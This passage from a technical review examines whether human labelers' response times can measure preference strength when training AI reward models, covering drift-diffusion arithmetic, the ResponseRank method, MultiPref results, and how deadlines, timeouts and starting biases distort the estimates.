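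Echenique and colleagues see response times as a way around this difficulty. They cite work from 1977 showing that Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, depends on the assumption that preference strengths can't be compared between people. If response times make these strengths comparable, we can average them. But the comparison is valid only if a unit of drift matters equally to everyone, and no timing experiment can test that assumption about people's welfare. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also acknowledge that using their results to judge a group's welfare requires comparable units.

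Whether to average at all is a moral question. Suppose one outcome is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that fitting a single reward model to conflicting labels involves a choice between values, though developers usually see it as a technical detail.

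Shirali and colleagues give a technical argument for averaging people's scores. A person's choices reveal only the differences between their scores, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing observable. A rule such as "maximize the score of the worst-off person" would depend on these arbitrary constants, while an average ranks the options the same way whatever the constants are. But so does a weighted average, and the researchers accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. They call the choice of rule "inherently a social and policy question."

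Counting strength also gives more influence to people with extreme views. The correction in the Pell Grant example is meant to do this, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous." They also point out that labelers can already gain influence by misreporting their preferences. If developers weighted choices by speed, a labeler who knew this could gain more influence by clicking sooner.

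## Do recorded response times help with real labels of AI answers?

Recorded response times did not help in the most direct test so far. Kaufmann and colleagues used a method called ResponseRank to train reward models on real comparisons of AI answers, with each worker's response time as a sign of preference strength. These models were about as good as models trained with a random order in place of the times. ResponseRank did well with simulated times, and also on the real labels when it had a better measure of strength. The problem therefore seems to be the recorded times, which include much more than the time spent deciding.

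### What the clock records

Someone comparing two long texts spends most of the time reading. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, timed reading and choosing separately. Their crowd workers compared web pages for relevance to a search and had to click a button before the answer options appeared. When workers had to pick one page or the other, they took 34.2 seconds on average, of which 1.8 seconds came after they clicked the button.

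Those 1.8 seconds are not the decision time of the drift-diffusion model, because evidence builds up while a person reads and a button press can't separate reading from deciding. Most workers had probably made up their minds while reading and needed the remaining time only to find the right option. The middle half of the judging times fell between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds, which is very little variation for pairs that included both obvious and close ones.

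Response time also depends on the form workers fill in. When Hui and Berberich let workers call two pages equally relevant, judging took 2.1 seconds instead of 1.8, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.10). Workers then had to decide both which page was better and whether the difference was large enough to count, and they differed on how large it had to be. Agreement between workers fell from 0.50 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance. More elaborate forms don't always add much time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a plain choice between two long answers took 419 seconds, and a form that also asked people to mark the passages they liked and disliked took 455.

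Breaks are harder to deal with. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which logged how 21 people used the interface while judging AI answers, cut out every idle pause longer than 30 seconds. This is better than discarding the whole judgment, but it can also remove time spent deciding. A labeler who stares at two nearly equal answers for 35 seconds without touching the mouse looks idle, and long hesitation is the best evidence of a weak preference that response times can provide.

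People also speed up with practice. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. A 12-second answer would have been faster than the median in training but slower than the median a few weeks later.

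### Ranking by speed within a group

ResponseRank doesn't try to model any of this. It assumes only that, among sufficiently similar comparisons, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. The method has four steps:

1. Put similar comparisons into groups, for example those that one labeler made between texts of about the same length.
2. Within each group, order the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
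3. Add an imaginary comparison at the bottom, with a score gap fixed at zero.
4. Train the reward model to make these orders as probable as possible.

The fourth step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. Let s be the reward model's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one. The Plackett–Luce model fills the places in the ranking from the top down, and the probability that comparison i takes the next place is

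$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where the sum covers every comparison that doesn't have a place yet, including the imaginary one.

Suppose one labeler made three choices, and two candidate reward models assign them these gaps:

| Comparison | Response time | Gap in model X | Gap in model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 s | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Second | 50 s | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Third | 90 s | 1.0 | 0.5 |
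| Zero point | none | 0 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry penalty is the same for both models, because they contain the same three gaps and each gap has the correct sign. Both give the labeler's choices a probability of 40%. The ResponseRank penalty is lower for model Y, because the observed order has a probability of 18% (0.58 × 0.51 × 0.62) under model Y but only 6% (0.13 × 0.67 × 0.73) under model X. Training model X with ResponseRank would raise the first gap and lower the other two, even though the model already predicted all three choices.

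The zero point makes the reward model learn which output is better as well as by how much. If the model scores the rejected output higher, the gap is negative and the comparison falls below the zero point. A group with a single comparison gives exactly the Bradley–Terry penalty, so developers can mix timed and untimed labels.

Using only the order of response times has advantages over the methods in the earlier sections. If every comparison in a group includes the same ten seconds of reading, the ranks don't change, so nobody has to estimate the non-decision time. An hour-long break does no more harm than a shorter delay that also puts the comparison last. But differences in reading time within a group can change the ranks.

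Careless clicks are also a problem for ResponseRank. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model labelers who consider some comparisons carefully and choose at random on the rest to save effort. Their model doesn't include response times, but the random choices will presumably be fast. ResponseRank would then put them at the top of the group, and the reward model would learn some of its largest gaps from random answers. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether labelers repeat their own choices, which would help identify careless labelers before anyone trains on their times.

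### From simulated times to MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices and times, with 50 training comparisons per run. They divided the comparisons into five groups and made the times much longer in some groups than in others, as if different people had labeled them. ResponseRank matched the standard method with 61–83% of the data.

The saving was smallest when a drift-diffusion model generated the times, because those times were the noisiest. With all the data, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7%, and the correlation between the true and learned gap sizes rose from 0.50 to 0.56. The method helped only when it grouped the comparisons. When it ranked them all together, accuracy in the drift-diffusion simulation fell to 69.9%. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this ungrouped version as slightly better than the standard method, but their tables show it was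 worse in all three simulations.

The real data came from MultiPref, the dataset mentioned earlier that has four labels per pair. Its 227 workers judged about 10,500 pairs of AI answers, and two of the four labels on each pair came from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field. To imitate an ordinary dataset, the researchers drew one of the four labels at random for each pair and discarded ties. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model, and repeated the procedure 30 times with different splits of the data.

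For the version with response times, they compared only labels from the same worker on texts of similar length. They also ranked two comparisons at a time, since short rankings are more reliable when the signal is noisy. The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, a public reward-model test with prompts from elsewhere.

| What determined the order | RewardBench 2 score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking (standard method) | 52.6 | ±1.0 |
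| Random order | 47.7 | ±1.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 | ±2.0 |
| Stated strength, clear or slight | 53.2 | ±1.2 |
| Agreement among the four workers | 55.6 | ±0.9 |

Using response times lowered the score by 5.4 points, so a developer would have done better to ignore them.

On held-out MultiPref labels, accuracy was 72.4% with response times and 70.9% with the standard method, but this small gain probably came from less overfitting. A random order gave 72.2%, and the standard method reached 74.2% when the researchers trained it for two passes through the data instead of three. Fitting random orders pulls the gaps toward the same size, which makes it harder for the model to memorize the training labels. A developer could get a larger gain by stopping training sooner. Anyone who tests a timed method without a random-order control could easily mistake this effect for information in the times.

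### Why the times didn't help

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's long form hid the signal in the response times. The recorded time covers the whole form, in which workers chose an answer, said how strong their preference was, compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons.

This is plausible, but the researchers' own analysis suggests that response times also reflect reading time. For a typical worker, response time correlated with text length at 0.47. Across the whole dataset, its correlation with consensus, their stand-in for preference strength, was only −0.05. Comparing each worker only with themselves strengthened this to −0.08, but also controlling for length returned it to −0.05. If the data roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.05 means that the faster of two labels has the stronger consensus about 52% of the time.

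Reading alone could produce a correlation this weak even if decisions behaved just as psychologists expect. Suppose decision times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds and a correlation of −0.5 with preference strength. If reading and everything else add an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the correlation for the total time is

$$-0.5 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+20^2}} \approx -0.05$$

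These numbers are invented, but the spread is realistic. Hui and Berberich's experiment used a form with only one question, and the middle half of the total times still ranged from 18 to 41 seconds. A shorter form might therefore help less than Kaufmann and colleagues hope.

The test may also have somewhat understated how useful response times are. Consensus describes the group, but a worker who strongly prefers an answer that the other three dislike should still answer quickly. Discarding ties also removed 26% of the labels, including many of the weakest preferences, where a long response time would have been most informative.

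Kaufmann and colleagues recommend trying the method on datasets with simpler forms. A more decisive test would randomly give the same workers either the full MultiPref form or only the main question, and record when they answer that question. If the extra questions weaken the correlation between response time and preference strength, the correlation should be much stronger on the short form. If it stayed near −0.08, reading time or careless work would be the better explanation. Repeated labels from the same worker would measure preference strength better than consensus among workers, because each response time comes from a single worker.

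### Agreement and stated strength

The 3.0-point gain from agreement shows that ResponseRank can work on real labels. The agreement score is the votes for one answer minus the votes for the other, divided by four, with a clear preference worth 1 and a slight one worth 0.5. If three workers clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (3 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.63.

With agreement as the signal, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the standard method on RewardBench 2. But each of those pairs needs four labels, so replacing 100 ordinary labels takes 280 labels across 70 pairs. A developer could instead spend the same money on four times as many pairs, and the experiment doesn't show which would be better. Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement mainly to demonstrate what a good signal could do.

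Agreement also helped less without the ranking. When they trained a standard reward model to predict the degree of agreement instead of a simple choice, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The ranking method seems to make better use of the same information, so it is less likely to be the reason response times didn't help.

Stated strength is much easier to collect, since it adds one question to the form. Its gain of 0.6 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), partly because workers chose "slight" more often than "clear." A third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that the same worker had rated at a different strength, so the method treated them as ordinary labels.

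People's own ratings of how strongly they prefer an answer contain some information. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better," and ten of them judged 75 comparisons again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

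The 68% figure is also relevant to how much response times could help. If the two sessions were independent, at least 20% of single labels must have gone against the person's usual choice. (At 20%, the probability that two labels match is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.) The labels in ResponseRank's noisy simulations were much cleaner than these real ones, with only about 8% wrong.

If every real comparison were an 80–20 choice, the earlier calculation for timed labels implies that a perfectly measured decision time would help as much as collecting about 35% more labels. The gain would be larger for more lopsided pairs. But 75 comparisons by ten people give only a rough estimate, and no recorded time is close to a perfect measurement.

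### Are slow labels worse labels?

Response times might still help find mistakes. *Time to judge relevance as an indicator of assessor error* (Smucker and Jethani, 2012) proposed this use for search evaluation. In the image-labeling data described earlier, people mostly took longer on the pictures they got wrong.

The Setswana labels show no such pattern. Abdulmumin and colleagues found nearly identical distributions of time per label for tweets on which all three people agreed, tweets on which two agreed and tweets on which nobody did. The labelers also sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their speed had leveled off.

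This result is only weak evidence against the idea that a simple form would reveal the signal. The labelers did have a simple task, assigning one label to a short text, but there were only three of them, and they were classifying sentiment rather than comparing answers. The times are measured from one submission to the next, so they include breaks. The comparison also appears to pool all three people and all the batches. If so, differences in personal speed and practice could hide a real link, as they did in the ungrouped simulations.

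Two other patterns in the timestamps did accompany the fall in agreement. Two of the labelers increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as working on autopilot. The three labelers' agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets they all labeled within a minute of each other, compared with 0.65 on tweets they labeled more than a day apart.

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the second pattern to people judging more alike when they work in the same session. Tiredness could also explain it, because the later batches were the most spread out and ran into the end of the university term. Three people working separately would also be unlikely to reach the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may have sat down to work together and could have talked.

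### What people read before they choose

A slow labeler may be careful or undecided. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded the difference by blurring the text and having people reveal it with the mouse. Its 300 participants each judged ten pairs of AI answers, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

People reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and the rejected one in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% finished by reading the answer they chose, as if to confirm their decision. In about 18% of cases, they went back and forth between the two answers.

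Rereading and going back and forth both take time, but rereading was more common among people who agreed with each other, while going back and forth was more common among people who disagreed.

The data showed some sign of the expected link between speed and strength. People who disagreed took 338 milliseconds to read each word, while those who agreed took 315. Measuring time per word removes most of the effect of length, which was a major problem in MultiPref. But the difference is only 7%. Each person also belongs to two pairs of labelers on the same item, so the tests seem to count each label more than once, and the p-value of 0.006 is probably too small.

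Participants also skipped more words in the answer they rejected, about 22 compared with 16 in the chosen one, mostly near the end. de Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognize the worse answer before they finish it. If so, reading time is partly a result of the preference. A method that subtracts a text's estimated reading time from the response time would miss this. A labeler who gives up on a terrible answer after one paragraph, because they strongly prefer the other, would appear to have read unusually fast.

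People who agreed and people who disagreed read about the same share of the words, so skipping didn't predict disagreement. That is mildly reassuring about skimming, although three people can also agree because they all missed the same error in the last paragraph.

### Other datasets with recorded times

Several recent projects have timed real comparisons without using the times to estimate preference strength. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) used its times to measure effort, and reports that people needed 10.7 seconds per item to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds per item to rate them.

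*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a public set of 6,858 votes between AI-built websites, including only votes from people who had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes on the sites. The lower limit probably removes many careless votes. It also removes anyone who could see within 20 seconds that one site was far better, and a timed method needs those quick, strong preferences.

The logs behind *PERSONAJUDGE* contain enough labels to check whether response speed predicts preference strength within a person, but too few to train a good reward model. Each of the 21 people judged 100 items in each of two datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness, so researchers could compare each person's fast and slow answers. The median judgment took 47 or 48 seconds.

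The reading traces from de Langis and colleagues are already public and come closer to the data needed to follow up the MultiPref result. Participants made a forced choice and gave their reason only afterwards, and each pair has three labels, so agreement can be measured. Researchers could test whether the time spent going back and forth between the answers predicts disagreement better than total time does. But the mouse interface slowed people down, and each person judged only ten pairs, which leaves few to rank per person.

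## Can response times be trusted when labelers work against a deadline?

Response times can still be useful under a deadline. Chen and Krajbich found that people who had two seconds to divide money still took longer over close choices. But deadlines change how long people take to choose at a given strength of preference, and they cut some decisions short. Ignoring these effects can make weak preferences look strong, or make a bias look like a preference.

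### Labels made under different limits

As shown earlier, halving a labeler's barrier halves the score gap that a reward model learns from their choices and doubles their net votes per unit of time. Suppose a labeler prefers A to B exactly as much as they prefer B to C (v = 1), but compares the first pair at leisure (a = 1) and the second in a hurry (a = 0.5). A developer who trains on choices alone would conclude that the first preference is twice as strong as the second, while one who divides choices by response times would conclude that it is half as strong. Adding response times to a dataset collected under different time limits can therefore replace one error with an equal error in the opposite direction.

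Multiplying the two estimates cancels the barrier, as noted earlier. Chiong, Shum and colleagues (2018), in *Split-second Decision-Making in the Field*, write this as a single formula. If p is the share of labels for the better option, then

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\,E[T]}}$$

A companion formula gives the barrier. Chiong and colleagues studied phone users who had just watched a video advertisement and could either visit the app store or return to their game. Only 2% visited the store. When choices are this lopsided, the estimated strength of preference depends heavily on decision time. The formula for preference strength gives 1.37 in favor of returning to the game if the mean decision time is one second, and 0.68 if it is four. The published version, *Combining Choice and Response Time Data*, reports that estimates from a fuller model correlated with measures of engagement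 that were not used to fit it. This is useful evidence from outside the laboratory, but nobody in the study faced a deadline.

The formula gives an infinite preference when a vote is unanimous, which can happen often. For example, 20 labelers with a = 1 have a 70% chance of all agreeing on a pair with v = 2. Berlinghieri and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating one barrier from all the pairs together, then dividing each pair's log-odds by a multiple of that barrier.

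A shared barrier is suitable only for labels made under the same time limit. If a developer estimated one barrier for the hurried and unhurried pairs together, it would be 0.79, and the two estimated preferences would be 1.26 and 0.63, the same two-to-one error as with choices alone. Estimating a separate barrier for each limit avoids this error.

In the simulations in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, canceling the barrier worked less consistently than the plain ratio. But each simulated person had one fixed barrier, so there was no variation to cancel, and the results don't show which method is better under a deadline.

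Leftover reading time is a more serious problem. If every response includes an extra 0.25 units of reading, the formula gives 0.87 for the unhurried pair and 0.69 for the hurried one, because the same delay makes up a larger share of a short response time than of a long one. Berlinghieri and colleagues warn that their method may also perform worse when non-decision times are substantial. Those times will usually be substantial when labelers have two long AI answers to read.

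### Answers forced at a fixed moment

Suppose an interface hides the options after 0.25 units of time and requires an immediate answer, and everyone waits for this signal. All response times are then the same, so they contain no information about preference strength. The ratio of choices to times still produces estimates, but they are wrong.

To see why, recall that the average evidence at the moment of decision equals the drift multiplied by the mean decision time. This is true whether people stop at a barrier or at a signal:

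$$v \times E[T] = E[\text{evidence at the answer}]$$

If every labeler answers only when the evidence reaches a barrier, each vote represents evidence of size a, so the ratio equals v/a. But a labeler who must answer at a signal picks whichever option is ahead, however slightly, so a vote no longer represents a fixed amount of evidence.

With v = 1, the average evidence at the signal is 0.25. The evidence favors the better option 69% of the time, so the average vote is 0.38. If a developer assumes a = 1 and counts each vote as a full unit of evidence, the estimated preference is 0.38/0.25, or about 1.5. With v = 3, the average evidence is 0.75, the average vote is 0.87 and the estimate is about 3.5. A preference three times as strong therefore looks only 2.3 times as strong. The estimate cannot exceed 4, because a unanimous vote gives 1/0.25.

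A developer who knows that everyone waited for the signal can estimate preferences better by ignoring the ratio. In this model, the share choosing the better option is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of v√t, where t is the time of the signal. A share of 69% corresponds to 0.5 on that curve, and dividing by √0.25 gives the correct preference, v = 1. This calculation doesn't use the barrier, but it still needs repeated labels, and t must exclude reading time.

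### Answers that come too late

When tasks expire, developers have to decide what to do with the missing labels, and the easiest option is to drop them.

Dropping timeouts biases the estimates because they happen mostly on close comparisons. The next table assumes a fixed barrier of 1 and a time limit of 1 unit. Its last column shows a simple alternative, which keeps each timeout and adds the full limit to the total time without counting a vote.

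| Preference strength | Labels lost | Estimate if timeouts are dropped | Estimate if timeouts count as time without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.54 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1% | 3.07 | 2.99 |

Dropping timeouts removes the slowest answers, which makes labelers look more decisive than they are. Counting the time spent on timed-out questions removes most of this error, but less of it when the limit is tighter. With a limit of 0.5, labelers with v = 1 would lose 59% of their labels to timeouts. The estimate of v would be 2.4 if the timeouts were dropped and 0.75 if their time were counted.

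Psychologists also tend to discard late answers. To measure the effect, Leng, Fengler and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of 1,000 decisions with a deadline of 1.25 seconds in *The perils of omitting omissions when modeling evidence accumulation*. When they fitted a drift-diffusion model to only the remaining answers, the estimated barrier was too low, and the estimated drift became too high as more answers went missing. The bias appeared even when less than 5% of the answers were missing.

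When about 5% of responses were missing, a fixed barrier also looked like a falling one, which is a reason for caution about deadline experiments that report falling barriers. In another simulation, the barrier fell faster in one condition than in the other, and ignoring the timeouts made this difference look much smaller than it was.

Leng and colleagues correct for this by including the probability of a timeout in the model, using a neural network trained on simulated decisions. The corrected model recovered the true settings well for fixed barriers and for barriers that fell in a straight line, but less completely for curved ones. It could also estimate how many timeouts came from lapses of attention instead of hard decisions. That would be useful in labeling, where a missing answer may mean that the pair was close or that the labeler was distracted. But Leng and colleagues tested the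 correction only on simulated data, in which lapses followed the pattern that the model assumes.

A developer who has already discarded the timeouts may still be able to correct for them. Henrich and Klauer (2026), in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, call data truncated if nobody kept a record of the late answers, and censored if a count of them survives. They simulated both kinds, with a time limit set to cut off about a fifth of the answers, and fitted models that accounted for the limit. With 100 decisions per dataset, the estimated drifts correlated with the true ones at 0.93 for truncated data and 0.96 for censored data. With 500 decisions, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99.

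So a model can work fairly well without the count of late responses if it includes the time limit. The advantage of censored data may be even smaller in practice, because the simulation kept the choice that each late person eventually made, while a labeler whose task expires makes no choice.

Henrich and Klauer also caution against filling in missing choices by assuming that late answers would have split the same way as those given in time. The simplest drift-diffusion model implies that assumption, because choice and decision time are independent for a given preference and barrier. The assumption fails if people become less accurate as the deadline approaches.

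### Do standards drop as the deadline approaches?

Two experiments with moving dots give different answers. Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, had 21 people judge which way the dots were moving, with and without a 1.4-second deadline. The penalty for missing the deadline was ten times the penalty for a wrong answer. The deadline cut the typical response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%.

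The average hides a steep drop in accuracy as the deadline approached. Accuracy peaked at about 84% and then fell to an estimated 50.4% for answers given at the last moment, which is no better than guessing. Without a deadline, slow answers were only slightly less accurate than fast ones. People working against the deadline apparently required less evidence from the start, and even less as time ran out.

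*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) tested ten people with deadlines of 0.8 and 1 second. It did not find that their barrier, the amount of evidence they needed before answering, fell as the deadline approached. Slower answers were slightly less accurate but still better than chance, and a model whose barrier stayed fixed within each decision could explain the decline.

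The incentives may explain the difference. In Karşılar and colleagues' experiment, late and wrong answers both earned nothing, so people had less reason to guess before time ran out. They also had little need to, because they answered in a little over half a second on average and missed only 1.7% of the shorter deadlines. This left few answers near the deadline to analyze. In Karşılar and colleagues' simulations, accuracy stayed above chance even when the barriers fell in the way that earned the most rewards, so accuracy above chance is weak evidence that the barriers were fixed.

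Labelers who earn nothing for an expired task have incentives closer to those in the second experiment. They also have minutes to watch the clock, which might make them more likely to lower their standards gradually. Neither experiment shows whether the incentives or the time available matters more.

If standards do drop, the ratio of choices to times exaggerates weak preferences relative to strong ones. People decide most strong preferences early, when the barrier is high, and many weak ones late, when a vote represents much less evidence. The answers forced at 0.25 are an extreme case. Methods that treat slow answers as a sign of weak preference would still be right about many of these forced answers, but some of the labelers might have had a clear preference with more time to read.

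### When a bias looks like a strong preference

The largest distortion comes from a biased starting point, such as when a labeler has no preference between two answers (v = 0) but starts a quarter of a unit closer to the barrier for the left one (s = 0.25).

| | Unhurried (a = 1) | Hurried (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the left answer | 62.5% | 75% |
| Mean decision time | 0.94 | 0.19 |
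| Score gap from choices alone | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Net votes per unit of time | 0.27 | 2.7 |

Hurrying roughly doubles the apparent preference estimated from choices alone and multiplies the estimate from the ratio by ten. The hurried labeler picks the left answer more consistently and decides five times as fast, and both changes raise the ratio just as a stronger preference would. The formula that cancels the barrier hardly helps, giving 0.26 for the unhurried labels and 1.2 for the hurried ones.

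Swapping the order of the options for half of the labelers helps, because the starting points then average zero and the pooled ratio is v/a again. The barrier-canceling formula is only approximately right here. With v = 0.5 and a = 0.5, it gives 0.43.

Response times may also help detect a bias that swapping can't remove, such as one toward longer answers. In the hurried example, choices of the favored answer take 0.15 units on average, while choices of the other take 0.31. A real preference with no head start would make both choices equally fast. A developer could therefore check whether people choose faster when they pick the longer answer.

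The check isn't conclusive, because the less popular choice also tends to be slower when preference strength varies from one occasion to another, even without a head start. Chiong and colleagues found such a gap among the phone users, who averaged 4.97 seconds when they visited the app store and 4.14 seconds when they went back to their game.

Chiong and colleagues' explanation involves another kind of time rule. Users had to watch a 30-second advertisement before they could respond, and the clock started only when it ended. Chiong and colleagues assume that people gathered evidence while they watched, so each person was already leaning toward an answer when the clock started. A labeling form that blocks answers for the first 30 seconds would have the same effect. Many labelers would have decided by then, and the recorded time would mostly measure how quickly they noticed that they could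 answer.

### Collecting timed labels

Most of these errors are easier to prevent than to repair. For each label, a developer could record the response time, the time limit, the order of the two options and whether the task expired. A response time is much harder to interpret without the limit that applied to it. Echenique and colleagues write that the standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, although MultiPref does.

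It would also make sense to record skipped tasks separately from expired ones. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* describes a similar problem with animals that break off a trial before choosing. Researchers usually discard those trials, which can bias the results if some stimuli lead to more broken-off trials than others. Labelers who skip hard comparisons because they expect to run out of time would bias a dataset in the same way timeouts do.

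Repeating a small set of questions under every time limit would let the developer estimate the barrier for each limit. Pairs of moderate difficulty are best, since a unanimous vote gives no usable log-odds. If the model is right and the reading time is known, 100 labels on a pair with v = 1 and a = 1 give the barrier with a standard error of about 5%. The developer could then multiply each ratio in the rest of the dataset by the barrier for its time limit. The repeated labels should come from many people, or from the same people after a long gap, so that labelers don't just remember their earlier answers.

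A developer who doesn't want to estimate barriers can restrict comparisons of response times to labels made under the same time limit. This extends grouping by labeler and suits ResponseRank, which uses only the order of the times within a group. But if a tight limit has strengthened a labeler's bias, the biased choices would still appear near the top of the ranking.

Deadlines may also affect response times on untimed work. In Karşılar and colleagues' experiment, each session with deadlines began with an untimed block. Answers under 0.8 seconds took 548 milliseconds in those blocks, compared with 602 in earlier sessions without deadlines. People may have become used to hurrying, or they may have had more practice. Randomly assigning some labelers to do the untimed work first and others to do it last would separate these explanations.

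Of these measures, modeling the timeouts has the most direct support, from two sets of simulations in which the true answer was known. Berlinghieri and colleagues didn't mix time limits when they tested their estimator, and the groups in ResponseRank's simulations represented differences between people, so applying either method to mixed time limits is an extrapolation. The case here for swapping the order of the answers relies on the model's arithmetic, which assumes that labelers' bias toward the left answer is equally strong whichever answer is on the left.
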